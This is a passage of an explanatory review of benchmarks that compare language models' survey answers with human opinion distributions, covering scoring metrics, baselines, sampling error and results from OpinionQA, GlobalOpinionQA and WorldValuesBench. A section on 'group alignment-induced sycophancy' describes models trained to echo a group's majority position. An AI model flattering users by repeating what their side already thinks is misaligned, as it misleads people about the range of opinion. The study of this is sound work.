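Assuming that the options are equally spaced can change a ranking. In the worked example, a model that always picks option 1 beats one that always picks option 3, with Wasserstein distances of 1.0 and 1.2. If the step from option 1 to option 2 were three times as large as the others, the distances would be 2.2 and 2.0, and the ranking would reverse. Option 2 is the best single answer under any spacing because it is the median, which doesn't depend on the spacing. Reporting one measure that uses the order of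 the options and one that ignores it takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

### What counts as a good score

An alignment score of 0.75 is less impressive than it may sound, because a uniform respondent always scores at least 0.5. Its score is lowest when everyone in the public picks the same end of the scale, and even then the probability has to move only half the length of the scale on average. Zhao and colleagues report the share of questions on which a model's rescaled distance is below thresholds such as 0.2. The uniform respondent in the worked example would pass that threshold, with a distance of 0.17. Two of the four models they tested, both with 7 billion parameters, did worse overall than the uniform baseline.

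"Random" can also mean picking one option at random for each question, and Santurkar and colleagues include a baseline that does this. If such a respondent puts all its probability on the option it picks, its average alignment score in the worked example is 0.58. The uniform respondent scores higher, at 0.83, because it spreads its probability across the options.

The majority baseline always gives the group's most common answer. In the worked example, its total variation distance is 0.60, three times the uniform respondent's. Meister and colleagues report 0.712 for the majority baseline and 0.363 for the uniform baseline, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. A distance of 0.712 would mean that, on average, only 29% of a group gives the most common answer. On four-option questions, the uniform baseline's distance from such evenly divided groups would be at most about 0.12, well below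 the reported 0.363.

The best model's score of 40.8 on SimBench means that its error was about 41% smaller than the uniform respondent's. The score doesn't measure the distance between the model and the uniform distribution, and a model can be far from both that distribution and the human answers. The score therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' inference that the model's predictions were closer to uniform than to the human answers.

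Distances between groups of people give a more intuitive yardstick. Santurkar and colleagues scored each of their 60 demographic groups against the whole US public, and every group was closer to it than any of the nine models. For most of the models, the score was comparable to that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The first comparison somewhat favors the groups because their members are also part of the public (women, for example, make up about half of it), but the comparison between parties doesn't have this problem.

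### The error that small samples add

Even a perfect model will miss the public's distribution if researchers estimate its answers from a small sample. This is why 30 draws from the true distributions had an average error of 0.115 in the tests by Meister and colleagues. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show how this floor depends on the number of draws $n$. With the constant from a normal approximation, the expected distance is roughly

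$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]\approx\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

In the worked example, even a perfect sampler of the public's answers has an expected distance of 0.12 with 30 draws, 0.07 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. Halving this floor takes four times as many draws. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the floor for the same number of draws.

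Subtracting the floor matters because very small samples can reverse a ranking. Suppose a researcher draws a single answer from each model. A perfect imitation of the public in the worked example picks each option as often as the public does, including option 1 40% of the time, so its one answer has an average total variation distance of 0.70. A model that always picks option 1 has a distance of 0.60 and appears to be better. Seven of the 25 studies in Libovický's list drew only one answer per question. Not all of them compared distributions, but any that did would favour models whose answers vary too little.

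Sampling error in the human answers also sets a floor on the distance. In the book survey by Meister and colleagues, each of the 346 people rated only 26 of the 235 books, which gives about 38 ratings per book, and fewer once the raters are split into Democrats and Republicans. A model that exactly reproduced the opinions of all American Democrats would still differ from the few who rated a particular book. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues avoided groups that combine traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples would have been too small.

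### High similarity and poor fit in a security survey

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for professionals in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. They took the published results of a survey of 20 practitioners and asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash, to answer as a population of 20. Each model did this ten times.

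By one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the models' distributions looked close both to one another and to the practitioners'. Giarimpampa and colleagues then compared the models with the practitioners by chi-square divergence:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_k\frac{(q_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}$$

On a score of $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where 1 is again a perfect match, most of the models did badly and their ranking changed. Each model's ten runs were nearly identical, so sampling noise in the models' answers doesn't explain the mismatch.

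Giarimpampa and colleagues call the first result relative similarity and the second absolute fit, but both measures compare the same human and model distributions, so the results differ because of the formulas. Suppose that 50%, 49% and 1% of people choose three options, and a model gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.97, but the chi-square score is 0.55, almost entirely because the model gives the third option ten times its human share. The models in the study also put too much probability on options that practitioners seldom chose.

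Which score matters more depends on the use. A 9-point error on a rare answer is minor in a summary of majority opinion but serious in a study of rare practices. However, the chi-square result may depend on one or two people's answers, because each practitioner in a survey of 20 accounts for 5 percentage points and an option that nobody chose puts a zero in the denominator. A second test, in which the models had to reproduce annual surveys of the profession from 2017 to 2025 (there was none for 2020), gives stronger evidence. Alignment was low in every year, even by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the models' answers did not follow the changes from year to year.

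### Which answers go together

All the scores so far treat each question separately. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses questions about satisfaction and happiness to illustrate the problem. Suppose two towns each have 100 people, of whom 60 are satisfied with their jobs and 60 are happy. In one town, they are the same 60 people. In the other, only 20 people are both, and everyone else is one or the other. The towns match on each question, so every distance above is zero. But a politician who wanted to know whether better jobs might make people happier would draw very different conclusions from the two towns.

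Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this kind of difference. For every pair of questions, one calculates the correlation between people's answers and arranges the results in a matrix $C$. The same calculation for a model treats each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent. The distance is then the size of the difference between the two matrices:

$$d=\lVert C_{\text{model}}-C_{\text{human}}\rVert_F$$

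The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm of a single matrix measures how strongly the answers to different questions are correlated. The published norms for people are between 1.06 and 1.66. With 143 questions, the ones on the diagonal alone would give an unscaled norm of about 12, so the published values are evidently rescaled and can only usefully be compared with one another.

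### Libovický's experiment

Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, all tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were in English, German and Czech, and the human answers came from the US, the UK, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. In one condition the model gave only a number, and in the other it wrote out its reasons first. The software either picked the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or sampled at a temperature of 0.7. To reduce refusals, Libovický made the questions less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life", so the models and the people answered slightly different questions.

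Besides Kullback–Leibler divergence and the self-correlation distance, the experiment used the mean squared difference between the average answers of the model and the public, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for English prompts and the US public:

| Model | Form of answer | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | Kullback–Leibler, sampled | Self-correlation distance |
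|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Reasons first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Reasons first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Reasons first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
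| Qwen 2.5 | Reasons first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

For comparison, the squared difference is 0.009 between the US and the UK, 0.022 between the UK and Czechia, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the largest for any pair of countries. When Mistral gave reasons and the software sampled its answers, its distance from the US matched the distance between the UK and Czechia. With the same prompt but greedy decoding, its distance from the US was almost three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

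Sampling reduced the squared difference in all eight comparisons. Asking for reasons while sampling brought Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen closer to the US public but doubled EuroLLM's squared difference. With greedy decoding, asking for reasons made Mistral's and Qwen's scores much worse. Libovický recommends asking for reasons and sampling at least 100 runs, but the evidence for sampling is stronger, given EuroLLM's results. The squared difference stabilized after about 100 runs, while Kullback–Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Matching the prompt's language to the country had weak and inconsistent effects.

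Mistral's best result on the averages came with a poor match in how answers correlate. Its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between countries range from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the US and Iran). The norm of its correlation matrix was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, so its answers to some questions were too predictable from its answers to others. Models were especially consistent on cultural identity and national pride.

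Matching the averages well doesn't guarantee matching the structure. Libovický describes a paradox in which the settings that best match the averages often match the structure worst, but the evidence for a general trade-off is thin. Across languages and countries, a smaller squared difference went with a larger self-correlation distance for Mistral (a correlation of −0.66) and Llama 3 (−0.37), but the relationship was weakly positive for EuroLLM (0.28) and Qwen (0.12). Not all the models were too rigid. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, its norm was 0.90, well below the American figure. When it gave reasons, its norm of 1.70 almost equalled the American one, yet its distance was still 1.29, so its correlations were about as strong as people's but between the wrong questions.

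Part of the excess consistency may arise because each run was a single conversation, so the model could read its earlier answers before giving the next one. People remember their earlier answers too, though less exactly.

### Other evidence on structure

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which compared two ways of making a small model, phi-3, represent ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of phi-3, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. On 193 World Values Survey questions, taken one at a time, the trained versions came closer to the groups' answers. The persona prompts reproduced the correlations between answers slightly better, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

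Williams and colleagues calculated correlations from the average answers of the ten groups, whereas Libovický used individual respondents. The group correlations show whether groups that favour one policy also favour another, which need not be true of individuals within a group. Williams and colleagues also used two measures of agreement between the matrices. Correlating the entries shows whether the model links the right pairs of questions, and the root mean square error also reflects whether those links have the right strength. Using both measures separates two errors that Libovický's single distance combines.

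Most people's opinions don't fit together neatly, so a simulated public in which everyone is as consistent as a party activist is unrealistic, even if its totals match those of the real public. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's classic 1964 argument that the public's beliefs are only loosely connected and that the connections are concentrated among the politically engaged.

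In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, models trained on complete questionnaires captured the relationships between answers better than models trained on single questions, but they usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less accurately.

Scores for the correlations between answers also need their own baselines. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses several that involve no language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question, so it matches the totals for each question but has no correlations between them. A stronger baseline, the Gaussian copula, is a standard statistical method that draws whole sets of answers with the right totals and the right rank correlations. Both need real survey data, so they can't replace a survey that hasn't been run. Where the data exist, a language model adds nothing unless it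 beats the copula.

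## OpinionQA: comparison with the US public

Santurkar and colleagues took OpinionQA's questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 US adults who regularly answer Pew's surveys. The polls ran between April 2017 and July 2021, and each had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Most covered a single subject, such as guns, race, trust in science or family life.

The researchers lightly edited the questions, rewriting those that referred to an earlier question, dropping those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer, and splitting lists into separate questions. They sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones. The 60 demographic groups come from 12 traits, including party, ideology, religion, income, education and age.

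Santurkar and colleagues give the total as 1,498 questions, but their counts for the 15 polls add up to 1,506, the number that several later papers use. They also used a subset of 500 questions on which groups often disagree, mainly to test steering, but *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes OpinionQA as consisting of 500 contentious questions. Two papers can therefore report scores "on OpinionQA" for very different sets of questions.

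### How Pew recruits and weights the panel

Pew chooses at random whom to invite to the panel, so nobody can volunteer. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2021), the first recruits came from random telephone surveys in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and half of the 19,718 people invited agreed to join. In August 2018, Pew switched to mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses, asking for the adult in each household with the next birthday. The six oldest polls in OpinionQA therefore relied entirely on people recruited by telephone, while the other nine included people recruited by telephone and by mail.

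Few of the people Pew first approaches end up in a given poll. The overall response rate was about 3% for a poll in August 2026 and 4% for one in April 2021. The 2026 figure is the product of four rates in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026): 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 92% of the members sampled took part.

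Survey weights correct for part of this loss. Each member starts with a weight based on the chance of selection, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the population, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people don't dominate the result. In 2026 these figures included age, education, race, religion, party, volunteering and the 2024 vote. Weighting cannot correct for traits that Pew doesn't measure. If people who join panels trust institutions more than others of the same age, education and party do, the weighted answers will still overstate trust.

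### When opinion has moved since the polls

Some of the questions are clearly dated. One is about whether there should have been more restrictions on public activity during the coronavirus outbreak, and another refers to Donald Trump's first election. Other questions still sound current, which makes it harder to notice that the public's answers may have changed. Wherever opinion has moved since 2021, a model that matched today's Americans perfectly would score lower than one that reproduced Americans' opinions in 2019.

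A low score can therefore mean that a model misrepresents Americans or that it is more up to date than the polls. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if one was trained on much newer text. Researchers would have to ask people the questions again to tell the two explanations apart.

### Representativeness, steerability and consistency

Santurkar and colleagues use three measures, all based on the alignment score. Representativeness is the alignment score between a model's default answers and the answers of the whole public or one group.

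Steerability is the score after the prompt has named a group. The researchers name it in three ways: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend. For model $m$ and group $G$, they keep the best of the three prompts $c$ on each of the $n$ questions:

$$S_m^G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \max_c A\big(D_m(q;c),\,D_G(q)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the alignment score on one question, and $D_m$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's answer distributions. Choosing the best prompt for each question requires knowing the group's real answers, so the result is a best case. A single prompt chosen in advance would usually give a lower score.

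Consistency is the share of topics on which the model is closest to the same group as it is overall. If a model is closest to liberals overall and on 12 of the 23 topics, its consistency for ideology is 0.52. The published figures are hard to interpret because they are averages over several traits with different numbers of groups. A model whose closest group varied at random would score about 0.5 on sex, which has two groups, but only 0.08 on religion, which has twelve.

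### The results of 2023

The nine models, four base and five tuned, came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine matched the general public's opinions less closely than any of the 60 groups did.

These are the representativeness scores of four OpenAI models for selected groups. The first two are base models and the last two are tuned.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
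| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |

The base models were closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little education. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberals and to richer, better-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the workers who gave feedback for an earlier published OpenAI model, who were mostly young and college-educated. But OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models, so the resemblance is only suggestive. AI21's tuned model kept the pattern of the base models, so tuning doesn't always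 shift a model towards liberals.

The differences between groups are small compared with those between models. Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to any other ideological group, but ada was even closer to them (0.798, against 0.721 for text-davinci-003). Calling text-davinci-003 liberal means that it resembled liberals more than other groups, not that it represented them well. Ada's high score doesn't make it a good model of the public either. It was the smallest of the nine models, and a later section considers whether such scores result from answers spread almost evenly across the options.

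Santurkar and colleagues also name groups that all the models represented poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. Ada scored lower with the oldest group (0.800) than with people under 30 (0.828), but text-davinci-003 scored almost the same with both (0.698 and 0.700).

Steering brought every model except ada somewhat closer to the groups. Most groups gained by similar amounts, so those that had been badly represented still scored lower than the others. Text-davinci-002 represented the groups most equally, with steered scores of 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans. The corresponding scores for text-davinci-003 were 0.767 and 0.748.

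Consistency ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were closest to liberals overall, were closer to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues don't treat this as a clear fault, since many people also hold views that don't fit one political camp.

### Leaning towards a group or copying its majority

A model can lean towards a group by giving answers in roughly the same proportions as its members, or it can reduce the group to its majority view by giving the most common answer nearly every time. To distinguish these cases, Santurkar and colleagues compare the model with each group's real answer distribution and with a modal version, in which practically everyone gives the most common answer. They produce the modal version by raising each option's share to the power of 1,000 and rescaling, which turns even a 51–49 split into near-unanimity.

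Suppose 70% of liberals favour a gun law and 30% oppose it. A model that favours the law 70% of the time has an alignment score of 1 with real liberals and 0.70 with the modal version. A model that favours it 99% of the time scores 0.71 with real liberals and 0.99 with the modal version. Both models lean liberal, but the second opposes the law only 1% of the time, even though 30% of liberals oppose it.

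On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 behaved like the second model, and its near-certain answers closely matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. None of the other eight models showed this pattern so strongly. The result helps explain why text-davinci-003's representativeness was so low even for the groups it resembled most.

A better match with the modal version of a group is weak evidence of a lean by itself. If every question has two options and the group splits by the same margin on each, any model that always gives a single answer will match the modal version better than the real group, as long as it picks the majority's answer more than half the time. The evidence of a lean comes from comparing groups, since text-davinci-003 converged on the majority views of liberals and moderates but not of conservatives.

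### A newer model, and how little training it takes to move it

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did about as well as text-davinci-003. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) measured its option-letter probabilities on all 1,506 questions. The model's representativeness was 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.039 for text-davinci-003.

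They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on small sets of examples. They trained some versions on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. They trained others on 100 conversations about music, in the voice of either a conservative country fan or a progressive fan of pop and hip-hop.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Democrats | Republicans | Whole public |
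|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.708 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.701 | 0.628 | 0.669 |
| Music, conservative | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.644 |
| Music, progressive | 0.696 | 0.620 | 0.663 |

Training on the right-leaning economics answers nearly closed the gap between the parties, and training on the conservative music answers reversed it. The changes also spread to subjects that weren't in the training data. After the left-leaning economics training, the gap in favour of Democrats was 0.14 on sexual harassment, as large as on economic inequality, although it was close to zero on race. An OpinionQA score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and a company that adapts the model can't assume that the score still holds.

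### Training models on the public's answers

Other researchers fine-tune models directly on survey answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, train models on SubPOP, which contains 3,229 American Trends Panel questions from polls that OpinionQA doesn't use. For each question, the prompt names one of 22 groups, and the model learns to match the distribution of that group's answers. The training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group's distribution to the model's, which discourages the model from predicting only the majority's answer.

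Suh and colleagues tested four base models on the 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers, both for the best result from prompting alone and for the result after training.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompting | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompting | General Social Survey, trained |
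|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Before training, the two Llama-2 models barely beat the uniform baseline of 0.178 on OpinionQA. Training reduced the distances by 32% to 40%, but even the best trained model was still about three times as far from the groups as a fresh sample of the same respondents would be (0.031). Extrapolating from smaller training sets, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07.

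A model could lower these distances by moving closer to Americans in general, even if it ignored the group named in the prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the model's answers with those of another group. Among real people, answers differ more when education levels are further apart. Llama-2-7B showed this pattern only after training, even though the training included just two of the six education levels. The training included no age groups, but it still reduced the model's distance from them, for example from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29.

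*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead trains Llama-3.2 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, on OpinionQA itself, using the answers of the whole public. On the 15% of questions held out for testing, training reduced the model's mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Without this training, choosing the single best temperature reduced it only to 0.17.

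The random split makes this an easier test than SubPOP's. OpinionQA turns each item of a list into its own question, so near-copies of a test question can appear in the training set. A second experiment avoids this by training on one of eight topics and testing on the others. Training improved the match for nearly every pair of topics. The gains were largest when the topics were related, such as when training on politics and testing on trust in institutions.

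The training made the model less accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with questions on subjects such as law and medicine. Its free-form answers, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare, showed no discernible change. A model can therefore move much closer to the public on the questionnaire without discernibly changing how it discusses similar subjects in conversation.

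In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewrote OpinionQA questions as chat messages and trained four models to prefer replies that took a group's most common position, separately for each of 13 groups. On questions where groups' most common answers differ, the models' agreement with their target group rose from 29% to 41% under the most effective method. Agreement was higher for Democrats than for Republicans before training and also rose more, so the gap between them roughly doubled.

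This training deliberately discards the disagreement that the modal test is designed to detect. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues argue that an assistant takes one position per conversation, so only the top answer matters to their test. That is reasonable for a single reply, but over thousands of conversations the model would present a group as unanimous. A method can also get better at predicting the top answer while remaining far from the full distribution of answers. Suh and colleagues tested an older method that combines models trained on different communities' texts. It reduced errors about the top answer on OpinionQA from 73% to 56%, but its distance from the full distributions was 0.285, well above the uniform baseline.

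### What the dataset leaves out

OpinionQA covers only the United States and uses only English, although Pew also interviews people in Spanish. Because its answer options are fixed, a model can't raise a consideration the pollsters didn't list or explain that its answer depends on the case. Survey respondents face the same restriction, and some may choose the answer that sounds respectable instead of the one they believe.

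OpinionQA also defines each group by a single trait. It measures how closely a model's opinions match those of Black Americans or those of conservatives, but not those of Black conservatives. A model could match both larger groups well and still badly misrepresent people who belong to both.

Sample size is the main obstacle to combining traits. In Pew's poll of August 2026, the margin of error for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later was 7.5 percentage points, and dividing them by party or race would make it larger. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used the Cooperative Election Study, which had about 60,000 respondents in 2022. The large sample let them compare GPT-4o-mini with 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology on 84 questions. But they divided race only into white and non-white,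 so Black and Asian conservatives are in the same group.

### Whether to train for the score

Santurkar and colleagues warn that optimizing the score could reproduce prejudice, and that a model that adapts perfectly to each group could also deepen polarization by telling people what their side already thinks. Suh and colleagues have the narrower aim of helping researchers try out a survey before running it, for example by finding groups from which they need a larger sample. They don't propose replacing the respondents. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure.

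These positions are compatible if the trained model is only a forecasting tool, since accurate forecasts have to include unpleasant opinions. The case for training a general assistant this way is much weaker. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics, which raised its score with the whole public and nearly removed its partisan gap, both improvements by OpinionQA's measures. But when they asked the trained model open questions, such as what it thought about immigrants or Jewish people, 28% of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

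Training on OpinionQA also makes it less useful as a test, because a model may do well on familiar questions without representing people any better on new ones. Suh and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of OpinionQA's polls out of their training data. Anyone who trains on OpinionQA needs other polls, preferably more recent ones, to test the model.

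## GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench: comparison across countries

GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench compare models with people in dozens of countries. OpinionQA can't show whether a model's answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Nigerians, because only people in the United States answered its questions.

### The source surveys

The World Values Survey has carried out seven waves of interviews since 1981, and both datasets take questions from the seventh, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Its questionnaire has 290 questions for all participants. The first 259 concern values and opinions, under headings such as happiness, trust and economic values, and the rest cover traits such as age, religion and income. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents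 each. In a simple random sample of 1,000, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Samples of this size are large enough for national estimates, but not for estimates about small minorities within a country.

The survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language spoken natively by at least 15% of a country's population. Speakers of less common languages must answer in another language or not take part. For questions repeated from earlier waves, the organisers reuse the old translation so that a change in wording isn't mistaken for a change in opinion.

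Most of GlobalOpinionQA's 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, which cover politics, media, technology, religion, race and ethnicity. Durmus and colleagues can score a country only on questions that its people answered, so two countries' average scores may be based on different questions. Pew's sampling abroad resembles that of other large surveys. In a separate project on religion in Asia, Pew divided each country into areas such as provinces, chose places within them at random, and then picked households systematically, according to *Mind the Gap*.

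Comparing countries also requires an answer to mean the same thing in each of them. If people in one country avoid the ends of a ten-point scale out of politeness, their 7 may express as much conviction as a 9 elsewhere. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2016 analysis by the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's value scales cannot be meaningfully compared across countries outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a problem for a benchmark whose main purpose is to compare countries as different as Denmark and Egypt. The short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey has done better in such tests.

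The data are also getting old. Studies published as late as September 2026 still use Wave 7, so their human answers are between four and nine years old, and some date from the Covid-19 pandemic. Liu and colleagues tested which period's answers models match best, using 75 questions asked in each of the last three waves. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to those people gave in 2017–22 than to those from 2005–09 or 2010–14. The test covered only selected countries that the models already matched fairly well.

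### GlobalOpinionQA's three experiments

Durmus and colleagues tested a single chat model from Anthropic. It was trained mostly on English text, and most of the people who rated its answers were North American, though its training also included written principles encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the US.

In the first experiment, the model simply answered the questions. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think the English training data and feedback are the likely cause. However, the amount of training on human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions the model resembled, which is some evidence against feedback as a cause.

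The second experiment prompted the model to predict how someone from each of six countries would answer. On average, its answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, but individual answers could still be far from the survey results. When the question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans chose "morally unacceptable". When prompted to predict a Russian's answer, the model raised the probability of "morally unacceptable" to 73.9%. Its explanation cited Russians' conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

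The most common Russian answer was "morally acceptable", at 42.1%, but the model gave that option only 0.5%. It was therefore not just guessing the most common answer, which would be defensible under such a prompt. Its earlier answer was too permissive, but the stereotype that replaced it was less accurate, and the error on the "unacceptable" option grew from 30 to 43 percentage points. A country's average score can rise while answers like this one get worse.

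In the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. Using a language did not make the model's answers most similar to those of its speakers. Even in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of people in the US, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. On a question about calls for violent protest, the model defended free speech when asked in Turkish, but when asked in English how a Turk would answer, it said that the government should be able to prevent such statements, which was the choice of 57% of Turks.

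### WorldValuesBench as a test of prediction

Zhao and colleagues built 21,492,393 examples from the answers of 93,278 people in Wave 7. Each example consists of a person's traits, one of 239 questions, and the person's rating. There are up to 42 traits, so a researcher can describe someone in great or little detail.

The task in WorldValuesBench is to predict a participant's answer, so a model can get a perfect score whatever its own values are. Even in the comparison condition, where the prompt leaves out the participant's traits, the prompt tells the model to make assumptions about who the participant is rather than give its own view. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence of which country a model agrees with, although its name and its use of the World Values Survey suggest otherwise.

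The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the participants to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. All three sets contain the same 239 questions, so the training data includes 65,294 people's answers to the test questions. Good results after such training would show that a model can predict the answers of new people, but not that it can handle new questions. Memorization could help even a model that was not trained on this dataset, because, as Wightman and colleagues point out, current models have very probably been trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results.

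To keep costs down, Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on a small probe set built from 36 questions, the first three in each of the survey's 12 categories. They divided respondents into 48 groups by continent (six), urban or rural residence, and education (four levels), then excluded two rural Oceania groups that had too few people. For each of the remaining 46 groups, they drew five answers per question, giving 36 × 46 × 5 = 8,280 examples.

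The table gives the number of questions on which each model's rescaled Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell below two thresholds:

| Model | Within 0.2 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 of 36 (75.0%) | 12 (33.3%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 26 (72.2%) | 6 (16.7%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 9 (25.0%) | 2 (5.6%) |
| Alpaca-7B | 4 (11.1%) | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo led by only one question out of 36 at the looser threshold, but at the stricter threshold it got twice as many questions right as Mixtral. Adding the participants' traits to the prompt improved the results of these two models but worsened those of the two smaller ones, Vicuna and Alpaca. This suggests that the smaller models processed the longer prompt poorly or made wrong inferences from it. All four models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current AI.

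### What five answers per group can support

The figures in the table pool all 46 groups, so each question has 230 human answers and 230 predictions, which is enough to keep sampling error small. For example, if 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a population chose the four options of a question, two random samples of 230 from this population would be about 0.03 apart on average.

Within a single group, however, two samples of five from the same population would be about 0.20 apart on average, which is the looser threshold. A model that imitated rural European graduates perfectly would therefore fail about as often as it passed, so the probe set can't show which of the 46 groups a model predicts worst. It can be used to compare larger sets, such as urban and rural respondents, each with more than 100 answers per question. GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted urban respondents better than rural ones at the 0.1 threshold.

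Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, measured the distances between models and groups of World Values Survey respondents. The 95% confidence intervals for these distances were about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. WorldValuesBench has enough data for groups of the larger size, since its full test set contains about 300 people per group on average.

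The pooled distribution doesn't describe any actual population, because the probe set has the same number of answers from every group. Rural Europeans with little schooling count as much as urban Asians with a secondary education, who are far more numerous. The distribution is a reasonable basis for ranking models on a varied set of people, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's result of 75% of questions doesn't mean that it matched world opinion on three out of four.

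### Whether models resemble Western publics

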